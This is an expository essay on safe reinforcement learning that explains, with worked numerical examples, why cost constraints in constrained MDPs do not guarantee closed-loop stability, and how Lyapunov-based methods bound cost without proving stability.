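# Cost constraints and closed-loop stability in safe reinforcement learning: why one does not guarantee the other

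## What do a cost constraint and a stability guarantee each promise?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, through trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the program to avoid harm, and researchers usually write that requirement as a limit on an expected total of costs. Control theory, the older discipline of keeping machines on their intended course, centres on stability, which means that a machine should stay near a chosen operating point and return to it after a disturbance. The word "safety" can cover both requirements. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) uses it for both the stability of the system under a learned policy and the satisfaction of constraints, and notes that reinforcement learning by itself guarantees neither.

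### The system, the policy and the closed loop

The running example is a cart on a straight track with an upright pole hinged to its top. The task is to push the cart left and right to keep the pole from falling over. This old test problem is still in use. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their algorithm on a simulated version in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*.

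The state x contains what we need to know about the system at a given moment. For the cart and pole, this is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The action a is the push. Time runs in steps, and xₜ is the state at step t. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Control engineers call it the controller.

Once the policy is fixed, the current state alone determines the probability distribution of the next one. The system together with its policy is called the closed loop. If neither is random, the closed loop is a function f, with xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ). Stability is a property of the closed loop, not of the system alone, so the same cart may be stable with one policy and unstable with another.

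At every step the agent also receives a reward, say 1 for each step at which the pole is up. Most of the theory discounts later rewards. It multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value function of a policy gives, for each starting state, the expected discounted sum of rewards:

E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over all possible runs. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Discounting also shrinks the weight of later rewards, to about 0.37 for a reward 100 steps ahead and less than 0.01 for one 500 steps ahead.

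### The cost constraint

A policy can earn a high reward in ways its designer dislikes, for example by keeping the pole up while the cart races along close to the end of the track. The designer could subtract a penalty from the reward, but would have to guess its size. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) avoids this guess by keeping reward and cost separate. A Markov decision process is the set-up described so far, in which the distribution of the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a second running total, for cost, and sets a limit on it. Researchers usually cite Altman (1999) for the model, and *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) does too.

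In the notation of Chow and colleagues, the system incurs a constraint cost d(x) in state x. The cost is never negative and never exceeds some maximum. The constraint value function D(x) is the expected discounted sum of this cost when the policy starts in x, so it is a value function with cost in the place of reward. The constraint is

D(x₀) = E[ d(x₀) + γ d(x₁) + γ² d(x₂) + … ] ≤ d₀

where x₀ is the starting state and d₀ the budget. Among the policies that satisfy this inequality, the agent looks for the one that performs best on its task. D also obeys a one-step relation, D(x) = d(x) + γ E[D(x′)], where x′ is the next state: the total from here is the cost now plus the discounted total from the next state onwards.

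Suppose that for the cart and pole, d(x) is 1 when the pole leans by more than 12 degrees and 0 otherwise, and that γ = 0.99. Then D(x₀) is a discounted count of bad steps, averaged over runs, and is at most 100. A budget of 5 allows the pole to spend an average of 5 per cent of discounted time beyond the limit, but doesn't restrict how the bad steps are spread among runs. For example, a policy could drop the pole immediately and never raise it again in one run out of twenty, but hold it upright in the other nineteen. Its D(x₀) would be at most 100/20 = 5, which is within the budget.

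Under the CMDP definition, "safe" means only that a policy satisfies D(x₀) ≤ d₀. Chow and colleagues introduce safe policies informally as those that do not take the agent to undesirable situations. The inequality is more permissive, because it allows such situations up to the budget, and only a budget of zero rules them out. Kushwaha and Biron use a stricter definition, under which the state must never enter an unsafe set.

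The inequality also depends heavily on x₀, because it constrains only the total from that starting state or, in many papers, the average over a distribution of starting states. A policy may satisfy it even when D(x) is enormous at some state x near x₀, if runs from x₀ seldom or never reach x.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint and counts the expected cumulative form among the most popular. This form is attractive partly because the cost total has the same structure as the value function, so one can add a multiple of the cost to the reward, run an ordinary learning algorithm, and adjust the multiple until the constraint holds. Of the stricter forms in the survey, one requires the discounted sum of costs to stay under its threshold with probability one, which would disqualify the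 policy that drops the pole in one run out of twenty. Another requires the cost at every step to stay under a threshold with probability one.

Recent papers still constrain an expected total cost, but they define the total differently. *SGPC* (2026) uses the discounted sum over an infinite horizon. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sums the cost over a finite episode without discounting. It also requires the policy's expected total to respect the threshold in every episode of training as well as at the end, which is a considerably stronger demand on the learning process.

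### Stability

An equilibrium is a state x with f(x) = x, so the closed loop stays there unless something disturbs it. The cart and pole are at an equilibrium when the pole is exactly upright, the cart is at rest at the centre of the track, and the policy applies no push in that state. States are usually measured from the equilibrium, so the equilibrium is x = 0 and ‖x‖ is the distance from it.

Being an equilibrium is a weak property. A pencil balanced on its point is at one. What matters is what happens from nearby states, and Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, give the standard definitions for systems that move in steps. The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

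‖x₀‖ < δ implies ‖xₜ‖ < ε for all t ≥ 0.

An equilibrium is stable if, for every tolerance ε > 0, however small, there is a margin δ > 0 such that any state starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. If even one tolerance has no such margin, the equilibrium is unstable.

Lyapunov stability allows the state to stay near the equilibrium without reaching it. Convergence is a separate property, meaning that xₜ tends to 0 as t grows. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and the state converges to it from every start close enough to it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges, and it can be small. For example, a policy may recover the pole from a lean of 10 degrees but let it fall from a lean of 40. If the region includes every state, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable.

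The closed loop xₜ₊₁ = k xₜ, whose state is a single number, illustrates each case. With k = 0.9, deviations from the equilibrium at zero shrink by 10% per step, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. With k = 1, deviations stay the same size, so the equilibrium is stable but the state does not return to it. With any k above 1, even the smallest deviation grows without limit, so the equilibrium is unstable. A linear system with several state variables is asymptotically stable if and only if all eigenvalues of the matrix that maps each state to the next are smaller than 1 in absolute value.

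It may seem that convergence should be enough. If the state always ends up at the equilibrium, why ask for anything more? The trouble is with what may happen on the way. Imagine a mechanism that can only turn a pole clockwise, and let θ be its clockwise angle from upright, in radians, with

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + 0.1 (1 − cos θₜ).

A full turn brings the pole back to upright, so θ = 0 and θ = 2π are the same position. The pole stays still when upright and moves clockwise from every other position, so it always converges to upright. But if it starts 0.01 radians (about 0.6°) clockwise of upright, it cannot turn back. It hangs straight down after about 2,000 steps and takes roughly another 2,000 to return to upright. This excursion can happen however small the starting margin δ is, so the equilibrium is unstable even though every run converges to it. A real pole is never perfectly still, and each slight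 clockwise nudge would send this one through another full turn.

Randomness complicates matters. Take xₜ₊₁ = 0.9 xₜ + wₜ, where wₜ is fresh noise with variance σ² at every step. The noise keeps moving the state off zero, so strictly there is no equilibrium, and the mean of xₜ² settles at about 5.3σ² instead of going to zero. Researchers therefore work with several stochastic or weakened notions, of which two come up most often in reinforcement learning:

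- Mean-square stability, in the form that Han and colleagues use, requires the expected squared distance E‖xₜ‖² to tend to zero from every start within some ball around the equilibrium. In spite of its name this is a convergence condition, and it puts no limit on excursions along the way. It also presupposes noise that dies out at the equilibrium, which the noise in the example above does not do.
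- Uniform ultimate boundedness, or UUB, requires the state to come within a fixed distance b and stay there. In the version in *Toward Reliable Designs of Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning Tracking Control for Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2021), for every starting distance there is a number of steps after which ‖xₜ‖ ≤ b at all later times, and that number does not depend on when the clock starts.

UUB does not require an equilibrium. The state may keep moving inside the bound indefinitely, and whether that is acceptable depends on how large b is. Under Gaussian noise, a rare large shock will eventually push the state past any fixed bound, so the bound has to apply to an expectation such as E‖xₜ‖² instead.

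### Lyapunov's theorem

Checking stability from the definition would mean following every trajectory for ever. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way round this in 1892, and the discrete-time version of his result, as Bof and colleagues give it, runs as follows. Let x = 0 be an equilibrium of xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ), where f is locally Lipschitz (over small regions, nearby states have next states whose distance is at most a fixed multiple of their own). Suppose there is a continuous function V, defined on a region around 0, such that

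- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region;
- V(f(x)) ≤ V(x) for every x in the region.

Then the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable. If V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x in the region other than 0, it is asymptotically stable.

A function that meets these conditions with the strict decrease is a stability Lyapunov function. The word "stability" distinguishes it from what Chow and colleagues call a "Lyapunov function", which bounds a cost. V can be thought of as energy that the closed loop loses at each step, although it need not be a physical energy.

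In outline, the proof of stability uses a thin ring around the equilibrium, inside the tolerance ε. V is positive everywhere on the ring, so its minimum there is above zero. If the state starts inside the ring, close enough to 0 that V is below this minimum, it can never land on the ring, because V cannot rise. It also cannot jump across if the ring is wide enough for its position, because f is continuous and maps states near 0 to states near 0. The state therefore stays within ε of the equilibrium, which proves stability. For convergence, V must decrease strictly. If it levelled off above zero, the state would remain in a closed and bounded set that excludes the equilibrium. On such a set, V drops by at least some fixed m > 0 per step, so after more than V(x₀)/m steps it would be negative, which is impossible. Hence V goes to zero, and the state goes to the equilibrium, the only place where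 V is zero.

For xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function because each step multiplies it by 0.81. A suitable V is much harder to find for the cart and pole, and failing to find one doesn't show whether the system is stable. A suitable V also gives an estimate of the region of attraction. If the set of all states with V(x) ≤ c is closed and bounded, and V decreases strictly throughout it except at the equilibrium, then every run that starts in the set stays in it and converges to the equilibrium.

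The decrease in V has to hold at every state in the region, while the cost constraint limits only one number, the total cost from x₀. *LC-SAC* (2026), which proposes a learning algorithm with a Lyapunov condition, describes the decrease of V as a way to establish invariance and convergence, and bounds on expected cumulative cost as a natural way to express many safety requirements. The table compares the discounted constraint with asymptotic stability in its basic, deterministic form.

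| | Cost constraint, D(x₀) ≤ d₀ | Asymptotic stability |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | The discounted sum of a cost that the designer chooses | The distance of the state from the equilibrium, which must stay small and tend to zero |
| Starting states covered | x₀ alone, or an average over a distribution of starts | Every state close enough to the equilibrium |
| Times covered | All steps together in one sum, with weight γᵗ on step t | Each step separately, for ever, with no discounting |
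| Expectation or every run | Expectation over runs | Every run; mean-square stability replaces this with an expectation |
| Equilibrium needed? | No | Yes; UUB does without one |

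## Can a policy meet its cost constraint while the system is unstable?

Yes, a policy can keep D(x₀) within the budget d₀ while the state diverges to infinity. A policy that steers every state back to the equilibrium can also break the constraint. Five features of the constraint allow an unstable system to satisfy it, and each of the small invented examples below isolates one. Most use the one-number closed loop from the previous section, now written xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ, which is asymptotically stable when |a| is below 1 and unstable when |a| is above 1.

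### Discounting

Let a = 1.02, so that the state grows by 2% per step and doubles every 35 steps. Take d(x) = x² as the cost, γ = 0.9 and x₀ = 1. The cost at step t is then 1.0404ᵗ, and the discounted total is a geometric series:

D(1) = 1 + (0.9 · 1.0404) + (0.9 · 1.0404)² + … = 1/(1 − 0.93636) ≈ 15.7

This policy meets a budget of 20, yet after 350 steps the state is about 1,000 times as far from equilibrium as at the start. With each step, the cost grows by 4% but its weight in the sum falls by 10%, so each term is smaller than the one before.

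For general a and γ, the total discounted cost is x₀²/(1 − γa²), which is finite when |a| is below 1/√γ. The system is stable only when |a| is below 1. With γ = 0.9, the system is therefore unstable but has a finite cost for every a between 1 and 1.054.

*Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) defines a damped state, x̃ₜ = γ^(t/2) xₜ, whose undiscounted cost equals the discounted cost of the real state. Each step multiplies the damped state by √γ · a, here about 0.968, so it shrinks by about 3% per step while the real state grows by 2%. A finite discounted cost therefore implies that the damped system is stable, but not that the real system is.

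The same holds with several state variables if |a| is replaced by the spectral radius ρ(F), the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of the matrix F that maps each state to the next. Zhu, Gao and Li (2026), in *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control*, prove that the expected discounted cost is finite exactly when √γ · ρ(F) < 1, provided that every motion that grows fast enough adds to the cost. The algorithm in *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (2024) needs an initial policy with finite discounted cost, but such a policy does not necessarily stabilise the system.

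Even the policy with the lowest possible discounted cost can make a system unstable. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) covers linear systems whose cost is quadratic in the state and the control input. Its example has two state variables and a cost that is positive at every state except the equilibrium. The uncontrolled system has eigenvalues of 0.97 and −0.97, so it is stable. Yet the cost-minimising controller makes it unstable when γ is between 0.02 and 0.12. Outside that range, the system is stable under the optimal controller.

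This instability is hard to detect from the cost. De Brusse and colleagues found a stabilising controller whose cost was within 0.1% of the optimum at every γ for the starting state they examined most closely. To design a controller that is stable and has a bounded cost, they impose two matrix inequalities. One bounds the discounted cost using √γ times the closed-loop matrix, and the other guarantees stability using the closed-loop matrix itself.

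Discount factors around 0.1 are far below those commonly used in reinforcement learning. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) establishes a form of stability for optimal control in which γ is the adjustable parameter. For the linear systems above, the optimal controller is always stable once γ is close enough to 1. But these results concern policies that minimise the cost, whereas a constraint only bounds it, so the agent can incur cost up to the limit to earn more reward.

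An unstable system can therefore still meet its cost constraint at realistic settings, though over a narrower range of growth rates. *CUP* (2022), which proposes a safe learning algorithm, lists a cost discount of 0.99 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps for all five algorithms in its comparison. At γ = 0.99, the discounted total of the cost x² is finite if the state grows by less than about 0.5% per step. Suppose the state starts at 0.1 and grows by 0.4% per step. The discounted cost is 4.8, within a budget of 5, but after 1,000 steps the state has reached 5.4, 54 times its starting value.

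### A capped cost

The cost x² grows as the state moves away from the origin, but most safe reinforcement learning uses a cost with an upper bound, often 1 for each unsafe step and 0 otherwise.

Let the cost be 1 when |x| exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Take a = 1.1 and x₀ = 0.1. The state is 0.1 · 1.1ᵗ, which first exceeds 1 at step 25. From then on every step is a violation, and the total is

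D(0.1) = 0.9²⁵ + 0.9²⁶ + … = 0.9²⁵/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.72

The policy meets a budget of 1 even though the state exceeds 1,300 by step 100, because the cost of a step is the same there as at a state of 1.1. With the squared cost, the total would be infinite, because 0.9 · 1.1² is greater than 1.

Discounting still matters in this example because it gives late violations little weight. With γ = 0.99 and growth of 0.7% per step, the state takes 331 steps to cross the limit, and the discounted cost is about 3.6. In a 1,000-step episode, the policy would violate the limit on 669 steps and still meet a budget of 5.

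The ceiling on per-step cost also means that a large enough budget excludes no policy. If no step costs more than D_max, the discounted sum never exceeds D_max/(1 − γ), so every policy meets a budget at or above that value. For a ceiling of 1 and γ = 0.9, the value is 10. Undiscounted sums over a fixed number of steps have a similar limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses costs between 0 and c_max over H steps, so its total cost cannot exceed H · c_max.

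### A cost that is zero away from the equilibrium

The state can also stay away from the equilibrium without incurring any cost. Consider a point in the plane, and let r be its distance from the centre. At each step, the closed loop turns the point about the centre by a fixed angle and changes its distance to

rₜ₊₁ = 2rₜ/(1 + rₜ)

The centre is an unstable equilibrium. From any other start, 1/r − 1 halves at every step, so r tends to 1 and the point ends up circling at that distance. A point that starts 0.01 from the centre is more than halfway to the circle after 7 steps.

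Now let the cost be 1 when the horizontal coordinate is more than 2 from the centre, and 0 otherwise. A point that starts within distance 2 never leaves that range, so its total cost is zero. The policy therefore meets the constraint even with a budget of zero and γ = 1.

The Point-Circle task, a standard test in safe reinforcement learning that Chow and colleagues used, is similar. The agent earns reward for moving around a wide circle but must stay inside a narrow strip. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) gives the circle a radius of 15 and sets the cost to 1 whenever |x| exceeds 2.5. *LOCU* (2026) still uses a version of the task, with a reward proportional to the speed along the circle. An agent that came to rest would be stable in the usual sense but would earn almost no reward. A more natural requirement here is that the path be stable, so that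 a disturbed agent returns to it. The cost constraint doesn't guarantee that either, because the cost is zero everywhere in the strip.

Making the cost continuous does not necessarily help. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows the cost to be either an indicator of an unsafe set or a continuous function of the distance to the constraint boundary. Both costs depend on where the state is relative to the boundary, and the boundary may have no connection with the equilibrium.

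Zhu and colleagues give an extreme example in which the state doubles at every step unless the controller intervenes. The cost depends only on control effort and a term that rewards randomness in the actions, so the policy that minimizes it does not try to correct the state. Its discounted cost is finite even though the state grows without limit and the damped system is also unstable (√γ · a = 1.41).

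### Averaging over runs

A policy can meet its budget even if the state diverges in one run out of twenty, just as the policy in the previous section met its budget while dropping the pole that often. Suppose that a random draw at the start of each run fixes a for the whole run, at 0.9 with probability 19/20 and at 1.1 with probability 1/20. Let x₀ = 1 and γ = 0.9, with the capped cost of 1 when |x| exceeds 1. Runs with a = 0.9 have zero cost. A run with a = 1.1 violates the limit from step 1 onwards, so its discounted cost is 9. The mean is 9/20 = 0.45, which meets a budget of 1.

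How fast the bad run diverges makes almost no difference, because its cost cannot exceed 10 and so cannot raise the mean by more than 0.5. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process with a maximum temperature, where the constraint does not prohibit individual violations. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a violation. Limiting the average may be sensible for wear on a machine, but it is a poor way to protect a reactor that would be destroyed by overheating once.

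### The starting state

All the examples so far start away from the equilibrium in a direction that reveals the trouble. Now let the state have two components, x and y, with

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5 xₜ and yₜ₊₁ = 1.1 yₜ

The cost is x² + y², the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the run starts at x = 1, y = 0. Since y stays at zero, the state halves at every step and converges to the equilibrium. The total discounted cost is 1/(1 − 0.9 · 0.25) ≈ 1.29, and the undiscounted total is about 1.33.

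But the equilibrium is unstable. If a slight push moves y to 0.001, y grows by 10% per step and passes 1 after 73 steps. The discounted cost from that state is infinite. So D is 1.29 at the starting state but infinite at states arbitrarily close to it. Disturbances constantly push a real machine into such states.

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* constrains the average cost over a distribution of starting states. This helps only if the distribution covers the dangerous directions. If it varied x but always left y at zero, averaging would not help. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the starting states have some spread in every direction, which is enough for their linear systems. If the cost is capped, rare bad starts can also raise the average too little to violate the constraint, just as rare bad runs can.

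### Stable policies that break the constraint

Take xₜ₊₁ = 0.99 xₜ from x₀ = 1, again with cost x² and γ = 0.9. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable, and the state converges to it from every start. The total cost is

D(1) = 1/(1 − 0.9 · 0.9801) ≈ 8.5

which breaks a budget of 5. The state does return, but it is too slow. A faster policy would satisfy this budget from x₀ = 1, but none could satisfy it from x₀ = 3, where the very first step costs 9.

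Overshoot is a more worrying cause, since a system may move a long way off before it comes back. Consider

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9 xₜ + yₜ and yₜ₊₁ = 0.9 yₜ

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so this system is asymptotically stable. But from x = 0, y = 1, x climbs to 3.87 at steps 9 and 10, then declines. If the cost is 1 whenever |x| exceeds 1, the system incurs this cost from step 2 through step 34, for a discounted total of 7.8. A car with these dynamics would spend 33 steps outside its lane before returning to the middle.

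The constraint may even conflict with the equilibrium. *LOCU* adds a low-velocity constraint to its Circle task, which requires the agent to escape low-speed states. A policy that reliably brought the vehicle to rest would be stable but would incur the constraint's cost at every step from then on.

### Which changes remove which cause?

For each unstable example, the table shows whether one change to the constraint excludes the policy. "Yes" means it does. Setting γ = 1 here means summing the costs over all time without discounting.

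| Cause and example | Use squared distance as the cost | Set γ = 1 | Impose the constraint from every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting: a = 1.02, cost x² | No, the cost is already squared distance | Yes | Not if the budget grows with distance, as in D(x) ≤ 20x² |
| Capped cost: a = 1.1 from 0.1 | Yes, but slower growth could pass | Yes | Yes, because D(x) = 10 once \|x\| exceeds 1 |
| Zero cost away from the equilibrium: the circling point | Only if the budget is small, since circling costs 10 in total | No | No, because D(x) is at most 1 everywhere |
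| Averaging: one run in twenty has a = 1.1 | Yes, but slower growth could pass | Yes | Yes, because D(x) = 10 once a bad run exceeds the limit |
| Starting state: y grows by 10% per step | No | No | Yes |

No single change works for all five. For the circling point, the cost must be positive everywhere except at the equilibrium and γ must be 1, which together make the total cost infinite. The example with the hidden unstable direction needs a constraint that covers other starting states. If the cost is x², no fixed budget can be met at every state, because D(x) is at least x² and exceeds any fixed budget far enough from the equilibrium. The budget has to grow with that distance.

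Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a deterministic policy that must maximise one reward in every state, subject to a probabilistic constraint on another. They describe this class of problem as hard and note that the combined requirements can make the learning process unstable, which is different from an unstable closed loop.

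Setting γ = 1 can make the constraint useless under persistent noise. In the noisy system of the previous section, the mean of xₜ² never falls to zero, so an undiscounted sum of squared distances is infinite even though the system never drifts away. Discounting removes this difficulty. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (2025) points out that discounting ensures policies with finite cost exist for a large class of random systems.

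Papers that don't discount costs usually add them up only to some end point. Chow and colleagues use a fixed horizon for their robot navigation task, and *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds up costs until a stopping time. Anything that happens later doesn't count toward the constraint. The version of Point-Circle in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* lasts 65 steps and has a cost limit of 10. With the same episode length and cost limit, a deviation that starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% per step would pass 2.5 at step 58, incur a cost of 7 before the episode ended, and still satisfy the constraint.

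## What does the Lyapunov function do in Lyapunov-based safe reinforcement learning?

Chow et al. keep a policy within its cost budget by using a Lyapunov function as an upper bound on future cost. Despite the name, their algorithms do not guarantee stability, because even a system whose state grows without bound can have such a function.

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced the method for agents that choose among a finite number of actions. Chow and colleagues extended it to continuous actions, such as the speed of a wheel, in a 2019 preprint. They published a revised version in 2021 as *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*.

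None of the three papers claims a stability result. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow and his co-authors credit Perkins and Barto (2002) with using Lyapunov functions to guarantee closed-loop stability. They claim their own work is new because "no previous works have used Lyapunov approaches to explicitly model constraints in a CMDP". A footnote in the 2021 paper by Chow and colleagues adds that "safety" there means the CMDP constraint, not the hard constraints that control theorists usually have in mind.

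Chow and his co-authors were concerned with what happens during training. A learning algorithm tries many policies before it settles on one, and on a real robot each of them could do damage. The usual approach to a CMDP, the Lagrangian method, includes an adjustable multiple of the constraint cost in the objective. Its final policy should meet the constraint, but earlier ones may not. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, is designed to keep the intermediate policies within the constraint as well, by checking an approximate version of it at each small update. Chow and his co-authors wanted the same protection from a method that works with a wider range of learning algorithms.

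### One inequality for every state

The method starts from a baseline policy that already meets the budget. One way to obtain such a policy is to ignore the task and minimise the constraint cost alone. A constraint Lyapunov function for this baseline is a function L that is never negative and satisfies

d(x) + γ E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x) in every state x, and L(x₀) ≤ d₀

where x′ is the next state under the baseline. L(x) can be thought of as the amount of cost that a policy may still incur from x onwards. The cost in the present state, plus the discounted amount still permitted from the next state, must fit within the amount permitted now. The baseline's own constraint value function D always qualifies, because it satisfies the inequality with equality and is at most d₀ at the start.

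The inequality turns one condition on whole runs into a separate condition on the choice of action in each state, which is much easier to work with. Once L is fixed, the algorithm searches for a better policy among all those that satisfy the same inequality with the same L. Any policy it finds there meets the budget. To see why, apply the inequality at x₀, then apply it at x₁ to replace L(x₁), and so on:

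L(x₀) ≥ d(x₀) + γ E[L(x₁)]

L(x₀) ≥ d(x₀) + γ E[d(x₁)] + γ² E[L(x₂)]

and after n steps

L(x₀) ≥ E[ d(x₀) + γ d(x₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ d(xₙ₋₁) ] + γⁿ E[L(xₙ)]

The last term is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. As n grows, the remaining sum tends to D(x₀), so D(x₀) ≤ L(x₀) ≤ d₀. The same steps give D(x) ≤ L(x) for any other starting state x.

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* expresses this using the Bellman operator, which turns a function L into d(x) + γ E[L(x′)]. Applying the operator repeatedly to any bounded function produces a sequence that converges to D. The operator also preserves order, so if the first application does not increase L at any state, later applications cannot increase the result, and the limit D is at most L at every state.

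The proof does not use a distance between states, continuity or an equilibrium, so it would also hold for a board game.

### Sharing out the unused budget

If L is simply the baseline's D, the new policy may choose in each state only actions whose expected future cost is, on average, no higher than the baseline's, even if the baseline has used just a fraction of the budget. Chow and his co-authors therefore add an auxiliary cost ε(x) ≥ 0 to d(x), and define L as the expected discounted total of d + ε under the baseline. The baseline then satisfies the inequality with a margin of ε(x) in each state, and the new policy may use that margin.

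*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that some auxiliary cost ε, which may be negative in some states, makes L equal to the constraint value function of the optimal policy. Calculating this ε would require already knowing the optimal policy. The paper also gives an upper bound on ε, proportional to the difference between the baseline's action probabilities and those of the optimal policy. If the baseline is close enough to optimal, the L built from this bound admits an optimal policy, but whether it is close enough also depends on the unknown optimal policy.

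The algorithms instead choose the largest ε that the budget allows, by solving a linear program:

maximise the sum of ε(x) over all states

subject to E[ ε(x₀) + γ ε(x₁) + γ² ε(x₂) + … ] ≤ d₀ − D(x₀)

where the expectation and D both refer to the baseline. Since there is only one constraint besides ε ≥ 0, the solution puts the whole margin on a single state, the one that the baseline visits least, where a unit of ε uses up the least budget. The alternative is to give every state the same margin, which comes to (1 − γ)(d₀ − D(x₀)). With γ = 0.99, a budget of 5 and a baseline cost of 2, that is 0.03 per step. Without discounting, the unused budget is divided by the expected number of steps in a run.

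In an invented example, a robot can reach its goal in 20 moves by a clear route. At a fork with 12 moves left, it could instead step onto an obstacle that is 3 moves from the goal. Each step on an obstacle costs 1, there is no discounting, and the budget is 0.5, so the robot may take the shortcut in at most half of its runs. The baseline never takes the shortcut, so its cost is 0, and splitting the unused budget equally over the 20 steps gives a margin of 0.5/20 = 0.025 per step.

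L is then 0.025 times the number of moves left, plus 1 on the obstacle. It equals 0.3 at the fork, 0.275 at the next cell of the clear route and 1.075 on the obstacle. If the new policy takes the shortcut with probability p, the inequality at the fork is

0.275 + 0.8p ≤ 0.3

so p can be at most about 0.03. The algorithm now makes this policy the baseline, recomputes L and repeats. Each round uses up one sixteenth of the budget that remains, so p approaches 0.5 but never exceeds it.

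Chow and his co-authors call this loop safe policy iteration. They prove that, with a finite number of states and a known model, every policy in the sequence meets the budget and none does worse at the task than the one before. They do not prove that the loop finds the best policy. A variant, safe value iteration, also keeps every policy within budget.

### Enforcing the inequality on a neural network

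The inequality has to hold in every state, and a robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states. For a finite number of actions, *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes calculating the permitted action probabilities at a sample of states and training a network to imitate them. Chow and colleagues give two methods for continuous actions.

Parameter projection, or θ-projection, acts on the weights θ of the policy network. It replaces the inequality with a linear approximation around the current weights, averages this over sampled states, and looks for the best small weight change that satisfies the averaged condition. Averaging makes the calculation practical, but the condition no longer has to hold in every state, because slack in one state can offset a violation in another. When the margin is the same in every state, the averaged condition is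 the one CPO uses. Apart from its search over step sizes, CPO is therefore a special case of θ-projection, although it can be derived without a Lyapunov function.

Action projection, or a-projection, leaves the weights alone and corrects each action. The network proposes an action, and an extra layer at its output moves the proposal to the nearest action that satisfies

(a − a_B)ᵀ g(x) ≤ ε

Here a_B is the baseline's action and g(x) is the rate at which expected future constraint cost rises as the action changes. Suppose the action is a single number, the baseline's action is 0, the network outputs 1, g is 0.05 and ε is 0.03. This output would raise the expected cost by 0.05, which exceeds ε, so the layer reduces the action to 0.6. For a single constraint this correction has an exact formula, and the learning algorithm can train the network and the layer together. The formula also includes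 an optional term that pulls the action towards the baseline.

Both methods rely on a second neural network's estimates of future cost and on linear approximations that hold only for small changes, so an update can produce a policy that exceeds the cost limit. The algorithm can take steps that only reduce the constraint cost until the policy is back within the limit, or it can aim for a somewhat lower limit from the start.

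In the abstract of their 2019 preprint, Chow and colleagues described agents that act only through "safe policies", but by 2021 they had changed this to "near-safe policies". They also stated in the 2021 text that, because the algorithms do not account for approximation error, they "have no provable safety guarantee". The proof for finite problems therefore doesn't carry over to the neural-network versions of the algorithms, even for the cost constraint.

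### Why the inequality does not imply stability

Suppose, however, that the inequality holds exactly in every state. Rearranged, it becomes

E[L(x′)] ≤ (L(x) − d(x)) / γ

Where the cost d(x) is zero, the Lyapunov function L can grow by a factor of up to 1/γ per step, whereas a Lyapunov function used to prove stability must not increase. The permitted growth is about 11% per step at γ = 0.9 and 1% at γ = 0.99. Even at 1%, L can grow by a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps and about 150 over 500.

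The closed loop xₜ₊₁ = 1.02 xₜ from the previous section, with cost x² and γ = 0.9, shows that this room for growth is enough to admit an unstable system. Its constraint value function is about 15.7x². With L(x) = 15.7x², the left side of the original inequality is

x² + 0.9 · 15.7 · (1.02x)² ≈ 15.7x²

so the inequality holds with equality in every state. This L is continuous, zero at x = 0 and positive everywhere else. It has every property of a stability Lyapunov function except the decrease, and it grows by 4% per step as the state moves away.

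Starting from x₀ = 1, L exceeds the earlier budget of 20 by step 7. A new run starting from the state at step 7 would exceed the budget under the same policy, but the constraint applies only to x₀.

With a capped cost, L need not follow the state. In the earlier example, xₜ₊₁ = 1.1 xₜ from x₀ = 0.1, L = D starts at 0.72 and grows by 11% per step, the fastest growth the inequality permits, until it reaches 10 at step 25. It stays there while the state grows without bound, so a bounded L is no evidence that the state is bounded.

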